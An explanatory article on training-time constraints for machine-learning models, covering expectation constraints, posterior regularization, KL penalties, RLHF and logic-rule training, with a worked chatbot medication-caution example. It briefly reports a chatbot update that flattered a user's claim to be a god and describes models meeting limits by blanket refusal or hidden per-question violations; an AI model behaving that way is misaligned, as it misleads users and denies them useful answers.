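# Shaping model behaviour with training-time constraints or with human feedback

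## What it means to constrain a model during training

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data, but the result is rarely exactly what developers want. Developers use two families of methods to try to correct this during training. In one, the developer writes the requirement as a rule or a numerical limit and adds it to the quantity that training minimizes. In the other, people judge samples of the model's output, and training moves the model towards the kind they preferred. Developers now apply both to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often combine them.

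Constraining models with written rules is an older practice than training them with human feedback. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) dates the first hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules to the 1990s. Methods that limit a model's average output followed between 2007 and 2010, and *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) showed how several of them are related. Experiments on training agents from live human feedback had begun by 2009, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and ChatGPT made it famous at the end of 2022.

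### Replies as probabilities

A model takes an input $x$ and assigns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. A language model computes this probability by multiplying the probabilities of each token (a word or a piece of a word) given the ones before it. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.36. Asking the same question twice can produce different replies, so most claims about how a model behaves are claims about how often it behaves that way.

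Take a chatbot that people ask for the right dose of a medicine. Its replies fall into three kinds:

- an answer with a caution, such as advice to check the dose with a pharmacist (probability 0.5)
- an answer without a caution (0.4)
- a refusal (0.1)

The developer wants at most 10% of replies to be answers without a caution, but the model currently produces 40%. The limit doesn't specify what the surplus 30 percentage points should become. They could all become answers with a caution or all become refusals, and a model that refused every question would comply. Any method that enforces the limit has to determine what replaces the surplus answers.

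The probabilities are invented, but the worry has some basis. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from five companies and checked the replies for explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of replies from the one 2022 model they tested and in 0.97% of replies from the 2025 models. On questions about medication safety and drug interactions, the rate across all years was 2.5%.

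### What training minimizes

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The formula for the loss is the training objective. For language models the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded text, averaged over a dataset $D$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

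If the recorded reply to the dose question is an answer with a caution, and we treat each kind of reply as a single output, a model that gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, using natural logarithms. Fine-tuning continues this process from a model that has already been through a long first round of training. If it raised the probability of the cautious answer from 0.5 to 0.7, the loss would fall to 0.36.

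A regularizer is a term added to the training objective that penalizes unwanted solutions whatever the labelled examples say:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $R$ measures the unwanted behaviour, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gets in the loss. Let $R$ be the amount by which the share of answers without a caution exceeds 10%. The dose model then has $R = 0.3$, and with $\lambda = 2$ its loss rises from 0.69 to 1.29. If the labelled examples are confident answers without cautions, the two terms conflict, and $\lambda$ determines how closely the model follows the examples. This $R$ is useful because computing it requires only questions, so nobody has to write correct replies.

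The share of answers without a caution is an instance of an expectation, which is an average weighted by probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\phi] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\phi(y)$$

The function $\phi$ can be any measurable feature of a reply, such as its length. If cautious answers are 60 words long, answers without a caution 40 and refusals 10, the expected length is $0.5 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 10 = 47$ words. If $\phi$ instead equals 1 for an answer without a caution and 0 for anything else, its expectation is 0.4. The developer's requirement is then $\mathbb{E}_p[\phi] \le 0.1$. A requirement of this form is called an expectation constraint.

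Enforcing such a limit changes the model, and developers generally want to change as little else as possible. That calls for a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If training moved the dose model from $p = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ to $q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, it would be about 0.023.

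The order of the two distributions matters. For a more drastic change, to $q = (0.89, 0.01, 0.10)$, the formula gives about 0.48, but swapping $p$ and $q$ gives about 1.19. The formula weights each term by the new distribution, so nearly eliminating a kind of reply has little effect on the total. After the swap, the weights come from the old distribution, in which answers without a caution made up 40% of replies, so their near-disappearance increases the total substantially.

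Both families of methods use the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a learned measure of what people prefer. Lambert reports that most implementations subtract from that score a multiple of the KL divergence between the model in training and the starting model. They put the model in training first in the formula, so the penalty grows when it concentrates on replies that were improbable under the starting model. Summing over every possible reply is infeasible, so implementations sample replies from the model in training and average the difference in log probability between the two models. RLHF with this penalty therefore uses both human preferences and a regularizer that developers specify.

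### Hard and soft limits

Suppose training has brought the dose model down to 12%. Under a hard constraint that model is unacceptable, however good it may be in other respects. Under a soft constraint it is slightly worse than a model at 10%. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) expresses the hard version as a penalty that equals zero when the model meets the constraint and infinity when it does not. The soft version introduces a slack variable $\xi$, the amount by which the model may overshoot the limit $b$:

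$$\mathbb{E}_q[\phi] \le b + \xi$$

With $b = 0.1$ and a penalty of 5 per unit of slack, the model at 12% receives a total penalty of $5 \times 0.02 = 0.1$.

Ganchev and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer penalizing slack over enforcing the constraints strictly. When there are many constraints, it can be hard to choose limits that any distribution satisfies all at once, and if none does, the strict version of the problem has no solution. A developer can also cap the total slack instead of penalizing it, and for every cap, some penalty strength leads to the same trained model.

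A hard limit can be a range instead of a single figure. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2012) gives the example of a program that sorts documents into those about IBM and those about Macs. Someone who knows only that 70% to 90% of documents containing "firewire" are about Macs can write that range into the objective.

### Limits on each reply and limits on an average

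An expectation constraint deliberately allows individual violations. Ganchev and colleagues illustrate this with a program that labels the words of a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. They want every sentence to contain a verb, but they require only that the expected number of verbs be at least one, so labellings with no verb can still have some probability. To rule those out, the program would have to check at every word whether there was a verb elsewhere in the sentence. Their model accounts only for dependencies between neighbouring labels, which keeps its calculations fast.

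The same permission can be more harmful with language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scores each reply with a cost, where anything above zero counts as unsafe. If a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, the average is −2.5. The model satisfies a limit of zero on the average cost even though the second reply is unsafe, which the paper calls "safety compensation". Its remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging, so the two replies average 2.5 and the model exceeds the limit.

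The dose example partly avoids this problem, because the count of answers without a caution cannot go below zero, so an extremely careful reply cannot offset one without a caution. Compensation between questions is still possible. Suppose people ask about ten medicines equally often, and the model always adds a caution for nine of them and never for the tenth. The overall rate is exactly 10%, so the developer's limit holds, but everyone who asks about the tenth medicine gets an answer without a caution, and that could be the medicine with the narrowest margin between an effective dose and a toxic one. Bellare and colleagues point out that an expectation constraint can apply to a single input or to a whole dataset. "At most 10% of replies" could mean either, so a developer has to decide which one to write.

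### Rules fixed in advance and standards inferred from judgements

To write a limit such as "at most 10%", a developer has to know what to count, and for many tasks nobody does. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. Any hand-written score has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. They instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips, asked which clip was better, and fitted a scoring function to the choices. About an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a score by hand.

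Under this approach, the developer would show people two replies to the dose question and record which they thought better. The developer would never state a figure of 10%. The eventual rate of answers without a caution would depend on how often the raters cared about the caution and how much it mattered to them relative to the rest of the reply.

A written rule still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a caution. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted disclaimers and referrals together on a five-point scale, and found that 97% of 908 replies told the patient to see a professional. Both teams tested Grok 3. The first found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, while the second rated 89% of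 its replies as explicit or urgent referrals. The definition probably does not explain the whole gap, because the questions also differed (the second team used only messages from patients with undiagnosed symptoms). Still, a developer who has not settled the definition can hardly tell whether the model is at 40% or already under the limit.

### Correcting replies at use

All of these methods change the model, but a developer can also leave it alone and correct its replies as it produces them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms: sampling several complete replies and returning the one with the highest score, or adjusting the probability of each token during generation. A cruder filter for the dose model would discard every answer without a caution and sample again, which would take about 1.7 attempts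 per reply on average. With correction at use, the developer doesn't have to retrain the model whenever requirements change. However, every reply takes more computation, and anyone who runs the dose model without the filter still gets answers with no caution 40% of the time. In the tests by Chittepu and colleagues, picking the best of several replies worked better than the other corrections at use and approached the results of fine-tuned models. Training and correction at use can also be combined. Ganchev and colleagues found that imposing a constraint again at use, on a model already trained with it, tended to improve results where this was possible. They could not do this for their grammar parser because the constraint relied on English translations that were missing at that stage.

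### Choosing between the two methods

A developer choosing between written constraints and human feedback needs to know whether the trained behaviour will carry over to new situations. Training enforces a constraint only on the training inputs. Ganchev and colleagues note that the trained model may miss the limit on new inputs, although it typically comes close if it has enough capacity. Their observation applies to new inputs that are much like the training inputs. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* examines a larger change, from text to images, in chatbots answering questions about low back pain. The chatbots attached a disclaimer to 207 of 250 replies when the question was pure text, but to only 14 of 50 when the task involved images. Three of the strongest models dropped from at least 84% to zero. The image tasks were few, and the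 result can't be attributed to any particular training method, but it does show that the chatbots' habit of adding disclaimers often did not carry over to a new format, even on the same subject.

Once the definition of a caution is settled, an outsider can check a model against a 10% limit on cautions by counting its replies. Bellare and colleagues argue that people probably find expected rates easier to interpret than raw parameter values. A collection of human choices records what people preferred but not why, so an auditor has to reconstruct the standard behind those choices.

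A model can satisfy a written limit in a way nobody intended, as the dose model would by refusing everyone. Human feedback can also fail, because people's judgements can favour the wrong quality. Lambert cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the chatbot affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy.

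## Setting a target rate with expectation constraints

To cut the dose model's answers without a caution from 40% of replies to 10%, the developer chooses a feature that a program can compute, sets a target for it, gathers questions on which the target must hold, and trains the model. Researchers developed this procedure on small models that tagged words, parsed sentences or sorted documents, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the mathematics applies to any model that assigns probabilities to its outputs.

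### Choosing the feature, the target and the questions

A feature can depend on the input as well as the output. For a program that sorts documents into IBM and Mac, Bellare and colleagues define a feature that equals 1 when a document contains the word "windows" and the program files it under IBM. They set its target at about 95% of the documents containing that word.

The calculation is much easier for some features than for others. Ganchev and colleagues prove that if a feature is a sum over the same small pieces the model uses, the corrected distribution has the same structure as the model, so the same algorithms can handle both. The number of verbs in a sentence is a sum over single words, so it suits a tagger that labels words in sequence. Whether a reply lacks a caution depends on the whole reply, so a developer with a language model would have to sample complete replies and check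 each one.

Sometimes the target follows from the task, so nobody has to estimate it. Ganchev and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to judge whether product reviews were positive, gave each classifier a random half of the features, and required the two to agree on unlabelled reviews, which sets the target at a difference of zero. They tested this on 12 transfers between product types, such as training on book reviews and testing on reviews of kitchen products. Accuracy was higher than the strongest ordinary classifier's in 11 of the 12, and about 2 percentage points higher on average.

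In other tasks the developer has to choose the target rate. Ganchev and colleagues trained grammar parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish by carrying grammatical links over from English translations. Some of those links were wrong, so the researchers required each parse to keep an expected 90% of them, which left the parser free to drop a few. They chose 90% by training models with different values on one part of their unlabelled text and checking which model kept the most links on the other part. Of the two kinds of parser they tried, the one that gained more from the constraint attached 66.9% of Bulgarian words and 70.6% of Spanish words correctly when trained on 10,000 sentences. A baseline that built complete parses directly from the transferred links scored 63.8% and 67.6%.

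The choice of questions determines what the average covers. A developer who gathers mostly questions about paracetamol has mostly constrained the model's behaviour on paracetamol. But the exact choice may matter little when the inputs are closely similar. Bellare and colleagues trained a program to split citations into author, title and other fields, using five labelled citations plus constraints. It labelled 75.6% of words correctly when they applied the constraints to the test citations, and 74.6% when they applied them to 1,000 other citations.

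### Finding the closest distribution that meets the limit

Posterior regularization is training in which the model imitates the closest distribution to its own that meets the expectation constraints. Finding that distribution is called projection. If $p$ is the model's current distribution over replies to a question and $b$ is the limit, the problem is

$$\min_q \; D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[\phi] \le b$$

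The usual way to solve a problem like this is to put a price on each condition and add it to the quantity to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \lambda\left(\sum_y q(y)\phi(y) - b\right) + \gamma\left(\sum_y q(y) - 1\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$, which cannot be negative, is the price of exceeding the limit, and $\gamma$ makes the probabilities sum to one. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ is zero:

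$$\log q(y) - \log p(y) + 1 + \lambda\phi(y) + \gamma = 0$$

Rearranging gives

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}$$

Projection therefore multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that depends only on the reply's feature value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The ratio between the probabilities of any two replies with the same feature value stays the same.

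It remains to find $\lambda$. Substituting the solution back into $\mathcal{L}$ leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, which mathematicians call the dual:

$$g(\lambda) = -b\lambda - \log Z(\lambda), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The right $\lambda$ maximizes $g$. The slope of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_q[\phi] - b$, the amount by which the corrected distribution still exceeds the limit. A program can start at $\lambda = 0$ and increase it until the excess disappears. If the model already meets the limit, the slope at $\lambda = 0$ is negative or zero, so $\lambda$ stays at zero and the distribution doesn't change. The dual has one unknown per constraint, whereas the original problem has one per possible output, which is far too many when the outputs are sentences.

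With an expectation constraint, the developer chooses the target rate and calculates the $\lambda$ that produces it, rather than choosing $\lambda$ in the penalty $\lambda R(\theta)$ and finding out afterwards what rate results.

### The dose model at 10%

The dose model starts from probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Only answers without a caution have a feature value of 1, so only the middle probability gets the factor $e^{-\lambda}$. Meeting the limit exactly requires

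$$\frac{0.4\,e^{-\lambda}}{0.6 + 0.4\,e^{-\lambda}} = 0.1$$

This gives $e^{-\lambda} = 1/6$, or $\lambda = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$. The three probabilities become 0.5, 0.067 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15.

Refusals have risen from 10% to 15%, although nobody asked for more of them. Cautious answers outnumbered refusals five to one before the projection, both have a feature value of 0, and so they share the surplus five to one. The projection isn't the only way to reach 10%, but it is the one closest to the current model:

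| Distribution | With caution | Without caution | Refusal | KL divergence from the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.226 |
| Surplus all becomes cautious answers | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.237 |
| Surplus all becomes refusals | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.416 |

A developer who wants no extra refusals can add a second constraint that keeps them at or below 10%. The third row shows the solution, with multipliers of about 1.86 on missing cautions and 0.47 on refusals. This distribution is only slightly further from the current model than the one without the second constraint. But the developer has to think of the constraint in advance. Without it, a model that had started with more refusals than cautious answers would have turned most of the surplus into refusals.

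A soft limit penalizes overshoot, which Ganchev and colleagues show caps the multiplier $\lambda$ at the penalty per unit. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. With a penalty of 5, the cap is well above the 1.79 needed to reach 10%, so the projection still gives a rate of 10%. With a penalty of 1, $\lambda$ stops at 1 and 19.7% of replies still lack a caution.

### Training the model towards the projection

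The projected distribution is only a target. To change the model itself, Ganchev and colleagues alternate two steps:

1. Hold the model fixed and project its distribution for each training input onto the constraints.
2. Hold the projected distributions fixed and train the model to imitate them, along with any labelled examples.

In the second step, training minimizes $-\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the usual training loss with $q$ in place of a single recorded reply. A developer could do this for a language model by sampling. Of 1,000 replies to the dose question, about 500 would be cautious answers, 400 answers without a caution and 100 refusals. If each answer without a caution counted as a sixth of a reply, the 400 would count as about 67, or 10% of the new total of 667.

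One round may not be enough, because the model uses the same parameters for every question and may be unable to match every projection at once. Suppose the first round still leaves 20% of answers without a caution. The next projection then needs a multiplier of only 0.81, so the correction shrinks as the model approaches the limit. Ganchev and colleagues prove that no round makes the overall objective worse, although the process can settle on a solution that is best only among those nearby.

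The developer can discard the projected distributions after training, so training can use constraints that would be too slow to enforce when the model is in use. For example, Bellare and colleagues required each field, such as the journal name, to appear at most once in a citation. Checking this requires looking at the whole citation, so they had to estimate the projections by sampling during training. The trained model labelled new citations at its ordinary speed.

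Ganchev and colleagues tested how well a simple model can learn to satisfy a constraint of this kind in word alignment, the task of matching the words in a sentence to those in its translation. Under ordinary training on 100,000 pairs of English and French sentences, the models matched each rare word with four or five words of the other language. A rare word occurs in few sentences, so the model can raise the probability of those sentences by linking the word to several others, while barely lowering the probability of other sentences. In the reliable hand-made alignments, 98% of links were one-to-one. The researchers therefore required the expected number of links for each word to be at most one.

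The constraint reduced the average entropy of the models' translation probabilities from between 2.0 and 2.6 bits to 0.6, roughly the difference between choosing among four to six equally likely translations and choosing between one and two. It also improved precision and recall. The models had no parameter for "one link per word", so they must have learned the preference by adjusting their existing parameters. Training with the constraint gave better results than applying it only at use to a model trained in the ordinary way.

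### Penalizing the model's own averages

A developer can also skip the projection and penalize the model's average directly. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, add to the training loss the divergence between a target $\tilde g$ and the model's average over a set $U$ of unlabelled inputs:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\tilde g \;\Big\|\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(y \mid x)}[\phi(x,y)]\right)$$

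Here $\phi$ is a list of indicators, one for each category of output, so its average is a distribution over those categories. For the dose model, the target is 10% of outputs without a caution and 90% everything else, while the model's average is 40% and 60%. The penalty before weighting is 0.226, the same as the divergence of the projection. The two are always equal on a single question because projection doesn't change the proportions within each category.

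With many inputs, the direct penalty is harder to compute. To update a parameter, the training program must calculate how that parameter's feature varies with the constrained feature across possible outputs. Bellare and colleagues compared running times for models that label sequences of words. By their formulas, with 11 possible labels, the direct penalty takes roughly 11 times as long as projection for a constraint on single labels, and 121 times as long for a constraint on neighbouring pairs.

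The extra work of projection sometimes improves accuracy. Bellare and colleagues trained a program to find the rent, size and other fields in apartment advertisements, using constraints and no labelled examples. With projection, the program labelled 61.2% of words correctly, compared with 66.6% with the direct penalty. They then added a constraint that 90% of words should have the same label as the word before, which raised projection's accuracy to 68.1%. This constraint would have been impractical with the direct penalty. On ten document-sorting tests, projection was significantly better in three and the direct penalty in two.

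Mann and McCallum describe a failure that can occur with either version when the target covers a whole dataset. If 50% of documents belong to one class, 35% to a second and 15% to a third, a classifier can match the target by giving every document those same probabilities. It then assigns every document to the first class, because that is always the most likely. Mann and McCallum discouraged this by sharpening the model's probabilities before averaging them. Matching the target this way would be less of a problem for a chatbot that samples its replies. The chatbot would leave out the caution in a random tenth of its replies to every question, which may be what the developer meant by 10%.

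### Shorter lists and noisier targets

Before these methods, *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2007) used constraints to relabel training data. The program scores each possible labelling by its log probability minus a penalty for broken rules, keeps the best one or the best 50, and retrains on those as if they were correct. One rule for citations allowed a new field to begin only at a punctuation mark. A model trained on 30 examples had merged an author's name with the title of a thesis, and adding this rule separated them correctly without changing the model's parameters.

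The developer has to set the penalties by hand, and the short list loses information about rates. If each of the dose model's three kinds of reply were a single output, keeping only the best would train the model to add a caution every time, whatever limit the developer intended. Keeping the best two, with a penalty of 2 for a missing caution, would train it on equal numbers of cautious answers and refusals.

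Bellare and colleagues used the same citation rules and reported higher accuracy than Chang and colleagues: 74.6% against 71.0% with five labelled citations, and 94.8% against 88.2% with 300. Much of the gap with 300 citations probably comes from Bellare and colleagues' more flexible model, which reached 94.0% without constraints. The result with five citations is better evidence for constraints, since the same model reached only 62.2% without them.

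In 2009, Percy Liang and two colleagues proposed a more general framework called "learning from measurements". Ganchev and colleagues explain that it treats a target as a noisy measurement of the true rate, and the developer specifies how large the error might be. The exact calculation is intractable. One approximation gives Mann and McCallum's direct penalty, a further approximation gives posterior regularization, and restricting the distribution to a single output gives constraint-driven learning. The methods differ mainly in how much uncertainty about the outputs they keep during training.

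Bellare and colleagues' method, alternating projections, has the same objective and the same two steps as posterior regularization with a penalty on slack. They reached it from the principle of maximum entropy, which says to pick the distribution that fits the known facts and assumes as little else as possible. In practice, they differed by setting targets for whole datasets and for inputs with particular words, while earlier applications of posterior regularization had mostly limited each output separately.

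### Marking words or marking documents

Whether writing rules is more efficient than judging examples depends partly on how long each takes people. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum timed three people doing both. The three tasks were sorting IBM from Mac, medicine from space, and baseball from hockey. For each task, a person marked which class each of 100 words indicated, or discarded the word, and then classified 100 documents, again with the option to skip.

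The researchers turned every marked word into an expectation constraint. If someone marked "puck" as a hockey word, the target was for 90% of documents containing "puck" to be about hockey. They trained one classifier on these constraints and unlabelled documents, and another on the documents people had classified plus the unlabelled ones. The design favoured classifying documents over marking words, because people had already practised by marking words and because the program picked the documents it was least certain about.

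Marking words was 3.7 times faster on average, and the final classifiers were 1 percentage point more accurate. For one person on the IBM and Mac task, the classifier was more accurate after 30 seconds of marking words than after 12 minutes of marking documents. An earlier note, *Generalized Expectation Criteria* (McCallum, Mann and Druck, 2007), reports that marking features matched marking examples in less than a tenth of the time, though only "in some cases". In simulations on nine datasets, Druck and colleagues assumed that marking a word takes a fifth as long as marking a document. With words suggested by a clustering program, they estimated speed-ups of 1.7 to 5 times on eight datasets and none on the ninth.

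Marking a word is efficient because it affects every document that contains the word. It also affects words that nobody marked. If "puck" is marked as a sign of hockey and "goal" often appears near it, training gives "goal" some weight as a sign of hockey too. When Druck and colleagues prevented the classifier from using unmarked words, its score on a 20-way sorting task (an average that balances precision and recall) dropped from 0.667 to 0.585.

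In *Reducing Annotation Effort using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, a draft of the study, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2007) doubted that annotators could estimate the rates accurately, so they asked only for the class and filled in 90% themselves. The published version suggests that precise rates aren't needed for good performance.

These tasks were unusually favourable for rules, because a document about hockey tends to contain words like "puck". No word identifies cautions about medicines as reliably. "Pharmacist" appears in many cautions, but also in sentences that only say where to buy the tablets. The study also compared rules with category labels rather than with choices between two replies. Its results support writing rules when people can name a visible sign of what they want. They don't show what to do about qualities that people recognize but can't describe.

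### Wrong targets, poor detectors and hidden violations

The harm a wrong target does depends on how wrong it is and on the task. Mann and McCallum tested this on a program that picks out names in text, where 84% of words belong to the most common class. Setting the target for that class at 61% reduced accuracy only slightly. When the task was labelling the fields in citations, their program labelled 24.9% of words correctly with one labelled citation and no constraint. Using the true rates of the fields as targets raised this to 37.3%, but using rates estimated from the single labelled citation raised it only to 25.5%. With 100 labelled citations, even the true rates did not help.

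In those tasks, a target is wrong when it differs from the true rate. A chatbot developer's target is a policy, so there is no true rate for it to match, but it can still fit the questions badly. If 30% of the questions come from pharmacists who need no caution, a 10% limit on plain answers forces the model to add a caution or refuse on at least 20% of all questions when a plain answer would have been better.

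A more serious problem arises when a program can't reliably compute the feature. Suppose the developer detects cautions with a keyword search, and the search mistakes one in five answers without a caution for cautious ones. The dose model omits the caution in 40% of its answers, so the search detects 32% of all answers as lacking one and misses another 8%. Projection reduces the detected share to 10%. The missed answers have a feature value of 0, so their share grows in proportion with that of the cautious answers, rising from 8% to 10.6%. The measured rate is then exactly 10%, but 20.6% of answers lack a caution. Further training could widen the gap, because the constraint doesn't penalize answers that the search misses. The same can happen if the feature is a score from another trained model.

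Even with a perfect detector, an average can hide violations, as in the earlier example of the ten medicines, and projection can concentrate them further. If a limit covers a whole dataset, projection applies the same multiplier to every question. Suppose 80% of questions are about common medicines and 20% are about rare ones, and the model omits the caution 30% of the time for common medicines and 80% of the time for rare ones. The overall rate is 40%, as before. A multiplier of about 2.17 lowers the overall rate to 10%, with 4.7% for common medicines and 31% for rare ones. Rare medicines' share of the missing cautions rises from 40% to 63%.

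Separate limits for the two groups would solve this, with multipliers of about 1.35 for common medicines and 3.58 for rare ones. But the developer would have to know in advance that the model did worse on rare medicines, or set a limit for every question. Ganchev and colleagues did the equivalent of setting a limit for every question in their work on word alignment. They gave each sentence pair its own constraints, and the program could project the pairs one at a time.

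## Training a network with logical rules

A target rate limits how often something happens, but many requirements are conditional. A developer might want the dose model to follow the rule "if a reply answers the question, it contains a caution". Any single reply either follows this rule or breaks it, which makes the rule hard to train on. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss were a count of broken rules, a small step would usually leave it unchanged, so there would be no direction to follow. The developer first has to turn the rule into a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's probabilities.

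### Degrees of truth

One way is to let a statement be partly true. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, used soft logic, in which truth values run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The network's probability for a statement serves as its truth value, and arithmetic replaces the logical connectives:

- "not A" has the value $1 - A$
- "A or B" has the value $\min(A + B,\, 1)$
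- "A and B" has the value $\max(A + B - 1,\, 0)$

When every value is 0 or 1, these formulas give the same results as ordinary logic. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is $\min(1 - A + B,\, 1)$. The dose model answers with probability 0.9 and gives a caution with probability 0.5, so the rule "if it answers, it cautions" has a truth value of $1 - 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.6$. If the probability of a caution rises by one percentage point and nothing else changes, the truth value rises by 0.01, so there is a gradient that training can use.

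A drawback of the arithmetic is that an undecided network can satisfy a rule completely. If a network gives statements A and B a probability of 0.5 each, "A or B" has a truth value of 1, even though both statements would be false a quarter of the time if they were independent.

### A teacher that follows the rule

Hu and colleagues combined soft truth values with posterior regularization. Their method trains one network, called the student. At every step, it also builds a corrected version of the student's predictions, called the teacher, and trains the student partly to imitate it.

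The teacher is a projection of the kind derived for target rates. The target is an expected truth value of 1 for each rule, with a penalty $C$ on any shortfall. If $r(y)$ is the truth value of the rule when the output is $y$, and $w$ is the developer's confidence in the rule, the teacher's distribution is

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-C w\,(1 - r(y))}$$

The expected truth value stays below 1 as long as any output that breaks the rule has some probability, so the multiplier always equals its cap, $Cw$. There is no need to search for the right multiplier, as there was with the target rate of 10%.

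Hu and colleagues set $C$ to 6 and $w$ to 1 for most rules. These settings multiply the probability of an output that completely breaks a rule by $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, before rescaling. For the dose model, the teacher would give 83.2% cautious answers, 0.2% answers without a caution and 16.6% refusals.

The student's loss has two parts, one for the recorded label and one for the teacher's prediction:

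$$(1 - \pi)\,\ell(\text{label}) + \pi\,\ell(\text{teacher})$$

The weight $\pi$ starts at zero and rises during training, because the teacher is only a corrected copy of the student and its predictions are poor while the student is untrained. After training, the developer can use the student alone, which doesn't need the rule, or correct the student's predictions with the rule. Hu and colleagues report results for both, and still call the corrected version the teacher.

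The paper's main test was classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The rule required a sentence of the form "A but B", such as "the acting is weak but the story is wonderful", to have the same sentiment as B. For example, the network might give "the story is wonderful" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but the whole sentence only 0.3. The paper's formula, which averages the two directions of the rule, then assigns a truth value of 0.95 to calling the sentence positive and 0.55 to calling it negative. The teacher uses these values to raise the sentence's probability of being positive from 0.3 to 0.83.

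The network without the rule classified 87.2% of test sentences correctly. The student reached 88.8% and the teacher 89.3%. Applying the rule only after ordinary training gave 87.9%, so most of the benefit appeared to come from using the rule during training.

The results differed on a second task, in which the network had to find the names of people, organizations and places in text. The rules excluded impossible sequences of labels, such as the middle of an organization's name directly after the start of a person's. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, rose from 89.55 to 91.11 when the program applied these rules while labelling new text, but only to 89.80 for the student alone. The student chose each word's label largely independently, so it had little ability to follow rules about neighbouring labels.

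### The same experiment with 100 random seeds

The gain of 1.6 percentage points for the student amounts to about 29 of the 1,821 test sentences. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, suspected that a difference this small could depend on the random numbers with which training starts. They trained the basic network 100 times on whole sentences, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%. They then ran Hu and colleagues' published code with 100 seeds for each version and averaged the results:

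| Training | Rule applied at use | All test sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| With the teacher | No | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| With the teacher | Yes | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Almost all of the improvement came from applying the rule at test time. On the sentences the rule covers, this raised accuracy by about 9 points, while training with the teacher raised it by about 2. Krishna and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions for these sentences and the projections of those predictions onto the rule. It averaged 0.27 after ordinary training and 0.26 after training with the teacher, so imitating the teacher had brought the network hardly any closer to the rule.

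A network can learn this pattern in its weights, however. Krishna and colleagues also trained ELMo, a network that had already learned from millions of sentences of ordinary text, on the reviews without giving it the rule. For this comparison they used labels for whole sentences only, which lowered the basic network's accuracy on "A but B" sentences to 78.7%. The basic network reached 83.4% when the rule was applied during use, and ELMo reached 86.5% without the rule. ELMo's divergence from the rule was 0.13, and adding the rule when the network was used made no statistically significant difference.

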